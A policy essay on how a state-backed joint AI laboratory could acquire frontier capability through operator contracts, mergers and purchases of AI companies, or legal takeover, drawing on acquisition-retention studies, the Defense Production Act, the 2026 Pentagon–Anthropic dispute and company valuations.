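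### What the states would get for their money

The strongest reason to hire a private laboratory is that doing so loses the least capability at the start. Engineers who remember old faults stay, as do the colleagues they would ask about them. MacAskill also expects some of the best American researchers to be reluctant to work for a government project, and under an operator contract they don't have to.

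The objections mostly concern later years. Governments that fund the work without doing it would have trouble telling an unlucky training run from a badly managed one. Paying the company's costs, as Intelsat did, is probably unavoidable in research this uncertain, but it gives the company little reason to limit its spending.

The ban on outside training would make both problems worse. If only one company may train frontier models, nobody can compare its price with a rival's. Rival teams would also get out of practice. If Hugging Face is right that people learn training by doing it, the operator's advantage over any possible successor would grow every year.

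How much this matters depends on why a country joins. Forethought describes the core of the plan as giving other countries a real say in a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. That might be a good deal for a country that mainly wants a share of the profits and a vote on when to release a model, since it has little need to know how the model was made. It is a much worse deal for a country that wants to depend less on American companies, because it would be paying one of them to get further ahead.

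### Clauses that would help

Member states could place their own staff inside the company's teams. Under an Intelsat programme that continued after 1978, members' employees did technical work at Comsat. The terms for lending staff would apply in reverse, with the states as home employers. The visitors should help launch and repair training runs, because they would learn much less by watching. If the company is American, the visitors would need the same standing export authorisation as staff working under a licence.

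The programme also needs its own technical office, with power to supervise the company from the first day. Intelsat's Secretary General lacked that power and, at first, had few technical staff. A few dozen people who have trained large models would be enough to ask the company hard questions, though they would be expensive to hire.

The company should send its records to servers the programme controls as the work happens, because it would have little reason to be thorough if it handed everything over at the end. The records should cover everything a good licence would. MacAskill's draft treaty gives the project ownership of the work it pays for, but the company will arrive with a codebase and recipes it developed earlier. Without a licence to those that continues after the contract ends, the programme could own a model and have no right to use the software that trained it. Rebuilding a small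 model from the records once a year would show whether they were good enough.

### Whether the right to replace the operator is credible

Any sensible contract would let the states dismiss the company. But under MacAskill's voting rules, choosing a new company is a major decision, so the United States could keep the old one even if every other member objected. An expiry date would protect the other members better. If the contract ran out after, say, four years, renewing it would presumably need two-thirds of the votes and six founders, so any four founders could block it. Intelsat's European members couldn't outvote Comsat, and they got their chance to change the arrangement when the temporary agreement was up for renegotiation.

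But members can only refuse to renew the contract if another organisation can do the work. A successor with only the records would face all the difficulties a licensee does, and the programme might lose a year or more while the successor caught up. The company could use this to demand a higher price for renewal.

One answer is to hire two companies from the start, which MacAskill's plan allows. The second might get a fifth of the computing power and train a smaller model in each generation, which would keep its team in practice and let the states compare the two companies. This would be very expensive and slow the main programme somewhat. The first company would also resist letting a competitor read its records, much as AT&T resisted sharing its chip process at SEMATECH. Even without shared records, the states could threaten to replace the first company far more credibly if a second team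 were already working.

The other answer is to copy Sandia. The company would move everyone working on the programme into a subsidiary with no other business, and the contract would oblige it to sell that subsidiary to the next operator at an agreed price. The states could then keep the team together without compulsory purchase. Some engineers would resign rather than change owners, but the ban, if it held, would make staff easier to keep by leaving them few other places to do frontier work. If the states also owned the models that the AI agents run on, the agents could stay with the programme whoever managed it.

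Sandia's staff joined a laboratory that already belonged to the government, while an AI company would put its most valuable people into a business that it had promised to give up. That is close to agreeing to sell the team in a few years, and the company would want to be paid accordingly.

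## Buying or merging laboratories by agreement

A company that has promised to sell its training team in a few years might be willing to sell it now. In a purchase, the joint laboratory buys the whole company, or the part that trains models, from its owners. In a merger, two or more laboratories become one, and their owners usually exchange their shares for shares in the new organisation. Either way, the joint laboratory gets the weights, code, contracts and AI agents at once, without the limits on use that come with a licence or a loan. The engineers remain free to resign.

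### Terms of a deal

States may not be able to afford a leading laboratory. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in an October 2025 share sale, more than ten times what the Centre for Future Generations proposes spending on a joint laboratory's first three years, and the leading companies are worth more now. A joint laboratory could probably buy only a smaller company with cash. To buy one of the leaders, it would have to pay in shares or future revenue, which would give private owners a lasting stake in a public project. In either case, it should hold back part of the payment until the staff it most needs have stayed for two years and a new team has passed the rebuild test.

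Two merged laboratories have two codebases that do much the same job. If they keep both, engineers have to make every fix twice, and people from one side can't easily help the other when a training run goes wrong. If they keep one, the engineers who wrote the other become beginners, although the joint laboratory paid for their experience. AI agents can translate the code, but the engineers still have to learn how the surviving system works and why it works that way. It would probably do the least harm to switch between training runs, after each team has finished its current model on its own software. The parties should choose the surviving codebase before they sign, because engineers who are about to lose theirs will want to know.

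The merged laboratory also needs one research director, and each company already has its own. Member states might prefer somebody neutral, as Japan's VLSI project did, but many staff may have joined their company to work for the director who is passed over. The contract should name the teams that will move intact, with their leaders, and set a period during which nobody may split them up. The rebuild test can help identify those teams, since it records which staff the testers had to consult.

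Employees of AI companies often hold shares that they lose if they leave too early. A joint laboratory without tradable shares would have to replace these with cash, for people who already earn far more than public employees. It would also have to tell them where they would work, what security clearance they would need and whether they could publish. California, where several of the leading laboratories are based, doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, so the joint laboratory would have to persuade staff to stay.

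### How many acquired employees leave

Companies that buy start-ups usually promise the staff shares that arrive in stages over three or four years, but many leave anyway. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) used US Census Bureau data on who employed whom in each quarter to follow the staff of about 3,700 high-tech start-ups acquired between 1990 and 2011. He compared 230,000 acquired workers with 1.6 million regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same year, and matched the two groups by pay, age and sex. Both groups were new to the same company, so a bad employer should have lost people from both.

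In the first year after the purchase, about a third of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of ordinary hires. (Kim's 2020 paper gives 34%, while Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, gives 33% from an earlier draft.) The gap then narrowed. The table below adds Kim's estimate of the gap to the departure rate of the matched ordinary hires.

| Gone by | Matched ordinary hires | Acquired workers |
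|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 11% | 33% |
| Year 2 | 35% | 49% |
| Year 3 | 52% | 61% |

Kim left out founders and the earliest employees, who may have had a say in the sale, but got similar results when he included them. He also left out roughly 10% of the acquired workers because they stayed with the buyer for less than two quarters, so the full loss is larger than the table shows. But more than half of the ordinary hires had also left by the third year, so a joint laboratory that recruited only through advertisements couldn't count on keeping its people either.

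Purchases by the largest technology companies were followed by a similar loss of staff. Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe (2025), in *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*, traced the staff of 487 start-ups that Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Facebook, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm had bought. Three years later, 45% of the staff remained according to the paper's introduction, but fewer than 40% according to its abstract. Other companies also cited the start-ups' patents more often when more of the staff had left, which suggests that departing staff took their knowledge with them. For a joint laboratory, this spread of knowledge would also be a security problem.

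### Why they leave

Kim's explanation is that acquired workers did not choose their new employer. Founders and early investors usually negotiate the sale, and most employees hear about it afterwards. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he gave an example based on a real purchase, in which an employee of an online fashion start-up learns that Walmart has bought the company and the job is moving to Arkansas. That person might have stayed if the buyer had been Amazon, which had also been in the talks.

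To test the idea, Kim measured how badly each buyer and start-up fitted together. He calculated what share of the people who left each company before the purchase had moved to young firms, since a company whose leavers tend to join start-ups probably attracts people who like start-ups. He counted a mismatch if the acquired company had a higher share than the buyer. He scored ordinary hires in the same way, by comparing their previous employer with the new one.

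If people leave because they didn't choose their new employer, a mismatch should make acquired workers more likely to leave but not ordinary hires, who knew what kind of company they were joining. Kim did find that a mismatch raised first-year departures by about 8 percentage points among acquired workers and by less than 1 point among ordinary hires. But acquired workers without a mismatch were still 17 points more likely than ordinary hires to leave in the first year, so they also left for other reasons, perhaps because they had lost their role or disliked the upheaval. By the third year this remaining gap had shrunk to about 4 points, which could be chance, while the effect of a mismatch was as large as before.

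The data do not distinguish people who quit from people the buyer dismissed, and a buyer who wanted only the technology might dismiss the staff. Kim found little sign of this. Start-ups with patents lost people at about the same rate as those without, and acquired workers who left were about as likely as other leavers to become unemployed. Neither check is conclusive, since a software engineer who loses a job can often find another quickly.

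The best-paid quarter of acquired workers were no more likely than the rest to leave in the first year, but they were more likely to leave in the second and third. Kim suggests that they were waiting to receive a large batch of their shares. He had no information on people's jobs, but Ng and Stuart (2022) got it from over 30 million résumés for *Acquired employees versus hired employees*. They found that the gap in departure rates between acquired and ordinary staff was wider for senior people and those with advanced degrees, and that acquired staff in key technical roles were among the most likely to leave.

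*Predictable Exodus* (2019), an earlier draft of Kim's study, cites contrary evidence from a sample of roughly 100 purchases in which the buyers mostly closed the start-up's product and kept its people. About 90% of the engineers stayed for at least a year. A joint laboratory would want the people too, so this sample may be the closer comparison, but a year is too short to show whether the engineers stayed after receiving their shares. The same draft describes Yahoo's 2005 purchase of Dialpad, an internet-calling company with 40 employees. Almost all of them moved to Yahoo, but more than 70% left within three years, mainly because they found it bureaucratic.

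Buyers can reduce the losses. In a later version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, Kim (2024) found that the gap was smaller among people who had been at the start-up longer, in teams whose founders stayed, and where the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. In purchases with a mismatch, turnover was about one point lower for each start-up the buyer had previously bought. But experienced buyers were no better at avoiding mismatches, and a new joint laboratory would have no experience of buying companies.

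### How far start-ups resemble frontier laboratories

Like Kim's start-ups, many frontier laboratories are young, and much of what a buyer would want is in their employees' heads. But the typical start-up in his sample had about 42 employees and the typical buyer about 1,900, while the leading AI companies have thousands. An engineer at one of these companies might keep the same manager and colleagues for years after a sale, which should make the change easier to accept.

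Other differences suggest that a larger share of staff would leave than in Kim's study. Researchers who can train a frontier model probably have better offers from rivals than most of Kim's workers did. Kim doubted that sudden wealth explained many of the departures, since most of the money from selling a start-up goes to its founders, but ordinary researchers at AI companies can hold shares worth enough to retire on. A laboratory owned by states may also suit staff less well than any corporate buyer would. Senior engineers left Power Jets, a British jet-engine company, after the state took it over.

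Kim's figures are therefore a better guide to who leaves, and why, than to how many people a joint laboratory would lose. The number of departures alone would not show how much capability the laboratory had lost, because it could lose a third of its staff and keep everyone who knew how to rescue a failing training run, or keep most of its staff and lose those people.

### The work of those who stay

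Several studies use patents to measure inventors' output after a takeover. Each patent names its inventors and usually their employer, so researchers can follow people from job to job. Kapoor and Lim (2007), in *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms*, found that inventors at acquired chip companies were less productive than inventors at companies that had not been acquired, which they attributed to weaker incentives. Over time, the acquired inventors' productivity converged with that of the buyer's own inventors. Acquired inventors were more productive when the two companies had similar routines and moderately similar skills, and when the acquired company was large compared with its buyer.

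*Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core* (Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick, 2006) studied 3,933 inventors at acquired drug companies and found that absorbing the company into the buyer generally reduced their output. Output fell most for inventors who lost the most status and were no longer central to the work. In a merged AI laboratory, the lead engineer on a codebase that the parties decide to abandon could easily end up in that position.

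*The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (Verginer, Parisi and colleagues, 2022) followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 takeovers between 1990 and 2010. It compared companies that had already been taken over with companies that would be later, because firms that attract buyers may differ from other firms. The takeovers reduced retention of inventors by 13.5% over five years and patent output by 35%, with heavily cited patents counting for more. Output fell more among inventors who stayed than among those who left, especially if their expertise was closely tied to the old company. It fell less among older inventors and those who worked in fields the buyer already knew.

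Ornaghi and Cassi (2026), in *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation*, used European patent records to study takeovers of drug companies. After a takeover, inventors were 8 to 18 percentage points more likely to stop patenting and 12 to 19 points more likely to move to another employer. The most productive inventors were also more likely to go. Those who moved produced about two fewer patents than similar people whose companies had not been bought, a loss of about 30%. Those who stayed produced nearly one fewer.

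These numbers may not carry over directly to AI. Frontier laboratories keep much of their best work secret instead of patenting it. Also, a drug company that drops a project after a takeover will file fewer patents even if its scientists are as able as before. AI moves faster too, so a two-year loss that might be tolerable in drug research could leave an AI laboratory several generations of models behind.

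### Mixing the teams or leaving them alone

Leaving an acquired team alone seems to help keep its members, and it spares them the loss of status that Paruchuri and colleagues describe. But the rest of the joint laboratory then learns little from them, and there is good evidence that mixing teams can raise output.

Chen, Hsu and Zvilichovsky (2020), in *Inventor Commingling and Innovation in Technology Startup Mergers & Acquisitions*, studied 6,478 acquired technology companies. Only 6.6% of the patents filed after a purchase named inventors from both the buyer and the acquired company, but companies with more of this mixing produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. The result held when Chen and colleagues used the opening of direct flights between the two companies' locations to account for the possibility that successful companies simply mix their staff more.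 Direct flights make working together easier but probably don't make anyone more inventive in other ways.

Ornaghi and Cassi similarly found that, among the drug companies' remaining inventors, those who worked with the buyer's inventors lost very little output, and most of the drop came from those who didn't. But buyers may have chosen the most promising new colleagues to work with, which would make the benefit look larger than it was.

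These findings can be reconciled if the harm comes from reorganising people and the benefit from working on the same problem. A joint laboratory could keep each training team whole, under its own leader, for at least one full training run. Meanwhile, staff from both sides could work together on data preparation or evaluation, where a mistake does less harm than in the main run. *Acqui-hires*, a study of start-ups bought for their staff, describes a similar approach. When a team has disruptive know-how, buyers tend to keep it whole, place it inside an existing unit and give its founder a senior post. Founders tended to leave early when the buyer absorbed the team in a way that did not suit its kind of knowledge.

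The buyer's own skills also matter. *Absorptive capacity and post-acquisition inventor productivity* (Hussinger, 2010) studied 544 inventors at European companies that were acquired in 2000 and 2001. The inventors were more productive afterwards if the buyer had a record of working with outside inventors and using published science. This fits the licensing cases, in which skilled recipients did best. A joint laboratory that buys a company before hiring its own experts may struggle to tell which of its new staff are right.

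Merging most of the leading laboratories would also leave researchers with fewer possible employers, which could reduce their output and pay. *Talent-Consolidating Mergers* (He and Xue, 2026) uses Census data on inventors' pay and jobs to study around 3,300 mergers between innovative US companies from 2005 to 2017. At the acquired companies, inventors left with far fewer possible employers in their field produced 20% fewer patents than inventors whose job market had changed little. After five years they earned 10% less, and they were less likely to move. He and Xue argue that these inventors had less reason to try hard because their employer no longer had to reward a good idea to keep them.

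Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC and MacAskill's plan would both ban frontier training outside the joint laboratory, leaving researchers with even fewer alternatives than the mergers He and Xue studied did. The ban would probably keep researchers in their jobs but might make them less productive. A joint laboratory could partly make up for this by giving them a written promise of bonuses for good results before they give up the chance to leave. A fall in productivity isn't inevitable, since He and Xue also found that mergers between companies with complementary technology raised inventors' output, particularly at the acquired company.

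### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Three technology companies have reorganised or bought in AI teams recently enough to compare how long each took to produce a strong model.

| What happened | Announced | Model | Months later | How it compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind | 20 April 2023 | Gemini 1.0, 6 December 2023 | 7–8 | Roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff | 19 March 2024 | MAI-1-preview, 28 August 2025 | 17 | 13th on a public ranking |
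| Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs | 30 June 2025 | Muse Wonder, 12 October 2026 | 15 | 44 on an independent index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 |

Google was the quickest, but it had the easiest task. It had owned DeepMind since 2014, so there was no price to agree and nobody got a new owner. DeepMind and Google Brain both used Google's own chips and much of the same software. Demis Hassabis, who already ran DeepMind, became head of the merged group, and Jeff Dean of Google Brain became chief scientist. Google told a conference on 10 May 2023, three weeks after announcing the merger, that it was already training Gemini, so some of the work must have started earlier. The largest version did not reach the public until February 2024, nearly a year after GPT-4. In March 2025, almost two years after the merger, Google took a clear lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro on LMArena, a website where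 people vote on answers from anonymous models.

Inflection was a start-up that had trained its own large models. Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 staff without buying the company. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to the models. In September 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that the arrangement counted as a merger but allowed it. A joint laboratory that hired a whole team and licensed its work might therefore face the same legal review as one that bought the company.

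Microsoft took 17 months to show a large model of its own, but that doesn't prove the team lost its skill. Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models, so it needed its own frontier model much less than a joint laboratory would. Its contract with OpenAI also restricted its work on the most advanced systems until the companies changed the terms in October 2025. Suleyman's group was running Microsoft's consumer AI products at the same time, and it trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 chips, far fewer than the leading laboratories were using by then.

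Meta's case is closer to what most blueprints for a joint laboratory propose. It had plenty of money and computing power, and recruited individuals from several rivals, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's new laboratory. Fifteen months later, Meta said that its new Muse models led on some agent tasks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave Muse Wonder 44 on its general index in November 2026, well behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

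Some of that gap comes from the comparison, because Artificial Analysis had scored the standard version of Muse Wonder and not the stronger Muse Wonder Full, and Claude Fable 5.2 came out a month later. Meta had also started from behind, since its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers in April 2025. That October it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, while the new laboratory was still getting established.

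Even so, money and well-known recruits were not enough for Meta to catch up with the leaders in 15 months. The new staff came from companies with different codebases and habits, and could not legally bring their old employers' code. They had to build a common way of working while competitors kept improving their own. Missing know-how probably explains part of the gap, but Meta's management or its choice of research could too, and we cannot separate these causes using the three cases. Nobody knows how well the three companies would have done without their reorganisations.

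Google's teams already shared the most and were the fastest, but the other two cases don't fit that pattern. Microsoft took on a nearly whole team with its leaders, yet needed two months longer than Meta, which recruited from several companies. Microsoft may have been slower because it had little need for a model of its own, so the dates don't show whether a joint laboratory would do better to buy one working team or to recruit the same number of top people from several companies.

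### Whether the staff would agree to come

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for international coordination on the pace of AI research. Signing the letter is very weak evidence that someone would move to a joint laboratory, because governments could coordinate the pace by treaty while everyone stayed in their present job. Some signatories might even refuse to move if they thought a joint laboratory would speed up the research.

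Signing a letter is also a much smaller commitment than changing employer, giving up shares or moving a family abroad. It is unclear from the total how many signatories train models, or whether any of them work together. Ten people from one training team would be more useful to a joint laboratory than a few hundred spread across sales, law and product design.

An earlier letter came much closer to an offer to move. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Microsoft had promised them jobs, and they knew whom they would be working for. Altman returned within days, so nobody found out how many would have gone. A large upcoming share sale also gave the employees a financial reason to want the company rescued.

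A joint laboratory could ask staff whether they would accept a specific offer that states the city, the pay, the research director, the codebase and the clearance they would need. An outside body should run the survey and keep individual answers from the current employer. The purchase contract could also make the deal depend on staff consent, for example by requiring 80% of a named list of engineers to accept written offers before the buyer pays anything. The owners would dislike this because it would give their employees a veto and make the talks hard to keep secret. But it would give staff a choice, which the acquired workers Kim studied did not have.

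Borrowing staff before a purchase or merger would be an even better test. After six months on loan at the joint laboratory, engineers would know what they were agreeing to, and the laboratory would know which of them it most needed to keep.

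## Taking over a laboratory by law

If a laboratory's owners refuse to sell, a state could take the company under its own law and then pass it on to the joint laboratory. The joint laboratory couldn't take the company itself, because an international body has only the powers its members give it by treaty, and no international body can seize a company.

A government can generally take over only companies incorporated in its country and property on its territory. Germany could take over an American company's data centre near Frankfurt, but the weights, the code and most of the engineers would still be in California. The United States would therefore decide whether to acquire most of the leading laboratories by law, and the other members would have to rely on it to share what it took. A treaty promise to share might not be enough, because American courts won't enforce some treaties unless Congress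 has passed a law to implement them. Congress would probably have to write the transfer into a statute.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the act's core section gives the government two powers. The first, which it uses regularly, lets it put its own orders ahead of everyone else's. The second, which it uses much more rarely, lets it make a company accept a contract, or allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. The government used the second power to ration aluminium and copper in the 1950s and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up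 to a year in prison.

The DPA could probably secure chips, cloud capacity and access to an existing model for a joint laboratory. The Act's definition of national defence includes some help to foreign countries. Know-how would be harder to get. The regulations normally let a company turn down an order for a product it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, and no frontier laboratory sells training in how to build a competing one. Some agencies think the Act reaches further, but Rozenshtein cites the former judge James Baker, who argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly.

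The DPA no longer allows the government to take ownership. Congress let the original Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Most of the remaining powers need regular renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives their latest expiry date as 30 September 2026, and the same agency's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill to extend them by five years. They lapsed for most of a year in 1990–91 and again in the autumn of 2025, so a joint laboratory that relied on them to get chips could lose its priority if Congress renewed them late. One of the few permanent sections may be more useful, because it lets competing companies cooperate under a government-approved agreement and gives them a defence against antitrust claims.

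### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement forbade the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see what the military did with the model. That autumn the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

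On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the government and its partners. Or it might use the DPA to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

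The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, one of his under secretaries wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating.

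Anthropic sued in two courts. It won a first ruling in California on 26 March, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair hearing. She pointed out that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. The under secretary, Emil Michael, responded that the company was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported.

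The appeals court sided with the government on 25 September, by two to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Lin's ruling remained in effect. The appeals court was applying a different procurement law, as Morse (2026) explains in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse expects the full court to agree.

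This fell far short of a takeover, since the government wanted two clauses removed from a contract and never took any weights, code or staff. Rozenshtein had argued that the DPA threat only needed to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, but Anthropic let the deadline pass. The government then stopped buying from the company, as any customer can, and went beyond an ordinary customer's powers by barring military contractors from dealing with it. Lin accepted that the department could choose its own supplier but ruled the wider measures illegal. Neither step would help a joint laboratory obtain the company's weights, code or staff.

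### Emergency powers, eminent domain and a new statute

In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to run most of the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, although no specific law authorized it. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he lacked the power because Congress hadn't given it to him. Presidents now take most of their emergency powers from statutes. The main economic one, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, covers property in which foreigners have an interest. It lets the president freeze that property, but confiscate it only during an armed conflict or after an attack, and only from the foreigners responsible.

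One surviving law, the statute that governs the military draft, lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain orders, though the government must pay for its use. But the orders have to be for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the American armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme, so the law would not cover a laboratory shared with other countries.

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation", which courts usually set at fair market value on the day of the taking. The power also covers property other than land. In the early 1980s the city of Oakland tried to take the Raiders, its football team, to stop them from moving to Los Angeles. California's highest court accepted that a city could in principle take a franchise, but a later ruling blocked the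 attempt because it would interfere with commerce between states. That objection wouldn't apply to Congress. But the federal government can take property only where a law authorises it, and the general laws that do so deal mainly with land.

The US government would almost certainly need a new statute. It could authorize and fund the compulsory purchase of all the laboratory's shares, permit the transfer to a joint laboratory, and deal with export rules and antitrust law. Congress can legislate quickly in a crisis. In July 2008 it created a regulator with stronger powers over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the regulator took control of both that September.

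The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a sudden takeover is unlikely. It predicts that the government will first demand information, then a say over which models companies may release, then priority access and classified projects. Nationalisation would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis intervened. The article treats the mention of "potential nationalization" in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn as contingency planning. Most of these steps would do little for a joint laboratory, because they tie the company more closely to one government without transferring anything to the others.

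### Foreign investors, trade secrets and staff

Foreign shareholders may have rights that American ones lack. Investment treaties typically let a state expropriate investors from the other country only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with prompt payment in full, and many let the investor take the state to international arbitration. For example, Singapore's state fund GIC invested in Anthropic before it went public, and the trade agreement between the United States and Singapore contains such a clause. Investors who win an award may still struggle to collect it. Former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos won $50 billion in 2014 and were still trying to collect it more than a decade later. The countries founding a joint laboratory could settle their own investors' claims in the treaty that creates it, but not those of investors from other countries.

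TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, is a weaker limit. It requires members to protect trade secrets from dishonest commercial practices, such as a competitor's theft. It does not clearly forbid a government from taking them and paying for them, and it has an exception for essential security interests. Only governments can bring a case, and the United States wouldn't bring one against itself for taking an American company. Even if another government won a case, the loser could appeal to a body that has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019. TRIPS would matter more if a European government took the secrets of an American company's local subsidiary.

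A state can't normally force people to work, and this rule affects know-how more than any other. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude in the United States, and courts there will not order an employee to stay in a job. European human rights law also forbids forced labour. Both allow conscription, and in 1941 Britain went further by barring workers in essential industries from leaving without official permission. In peacetime a state could discourage people from leaving by classifying training methods, as the United States does with the design of nuclear weapons, so that engineers who resigned couldn't legally use what they knew elsewhere. But this wouldn't make those who stayed explain a failing training run to their new colleagues.

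### Britain and China

Britain's Parliament can nationalise a company by passing an Act, and can pass one within a day. On Saturday 12 April 2025 it gave ministers control over the running of British Steel's Scunthorpe plant, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close the blast furnaces.

Britain might also pay less compensation than the United States would. When it nationalised the failed bank Northern Rock in 2008, an independent valuer decided that the shares were worth nothing without state support, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected the shareholders' complaint. In an earlier case about shipbuilders, the court had held that compensation could fall below full market value. The obvious British target is Google DeepMind, which is based in London. But its parent company is American and its models depend on Google's chips and software, so Britain would mainly gain offices and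 the employees who chose to stay.

China has stronger means of control and less need to take over its laboratories. The state already steers them through model registration, data rules, state procurement and control over computing power, according to The Cairo Review. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures if a laboratory became indispensable and resisted guidance, or in a crisis over Taiwan, and even then to start with tighter licensing and direct instructions. Beijing can also restrict people's movements: some of DeepSeek's staff reportedly had to hand in their passports in 2025. But The Cairo Review notes that Chinese policy documents still stress pay reform and letting people move between firms, and takes this as a sign that Beijing knows it can't keep its laboratories at the frontier by command alone.

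### What the owners would be owed

Anthropic is now fairly easy to value because its shares trade publicly. It sold them at $83 each on 19 November 2026, and they closed 17% higher that day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, 2026).

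| Basis | Calculation | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| First-day close | | $1.75 trillion |
| Offer price | 1.75 ÷ 1.17 | $1.5 trillion |
| Early December price | 1.5 × 1.45 | $2.2 trillion |
| The same with a 30% premium | 2.17 × 1.3 | $2.8 trillion |

The last row adds a premium because buyers of whole companies usually pay more than the market price, and the owners would ask a court to award one. Even without the premium, the $2.2 trillion price is nearly a third of what the US federal government spent in 2025, and more than fifty times what the Centre for Future Generations proposes for a joint laboratory's first three years. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5%, the interest would be close to $100 billion a year.

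The cost of a taking would depend heavily on its date. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) called Anthropic a $380 billion company in February, so the cost rose almost sixfold in under ten months. The shares fell below the offer price within a week of the flotation, and a taking while they were below it would have cost at least $600 billion less than one in early December.

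Courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the government's own project, so officials couldn't just talk the price down before buying. The ban on frontier training proposed by MacAskill and by Hausenloy and colleagues could cut the price much more. If a state introduced the ban first, as a safety rule for every company, it might owe the owners little for the loss, because American courts rarely treat ordinary regulation as a taking. If the ban and the purchase came together, the owners would argue that the two were a single scheme and claim the price from before the ban.

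A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would let the government acquire stock in the largest AI companies without paying for it. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on their stock, payable in shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). At early December prices, Anthropic would owe about $1.1 trillion. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them and have seats on the companies' boards. Owners would no doubt argue in court that the tax was in effect a taking. Even if the tax survived, the public would get income and votes, but the know-how would stay in the companies.

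### The 2026 debate

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for waiting until the price falls. They point out that models are expensive to train, lose their value within months, and compete with free models that are only slightly behind. If investors gave up on the companies, they argue, the government should turn the research arms into something like national laboratories and run the computing like a public utility.

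Three months later investors valued Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars, so it hasn't met the condition. If it did, compensation would be much lower, as it was for Northern Rock. But Schneier and Sanders would also match pay to the civil service's and let anyone dissatisfied leave. If other companies were still hiring, that would probably drive away many of the engineers a joint laboratory most needed.

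David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objects to government ownership. He says it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and give officials a tool to rewrite history, watch citizens and enforce opinions (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Hours after he said this, Trump spoke favourably of making the public a partner in AI companies. A joint laboratory in which no country had a majority would be harder to misuse in these ways, but under MacAskill's plan the United States would hold 52% of the votes.

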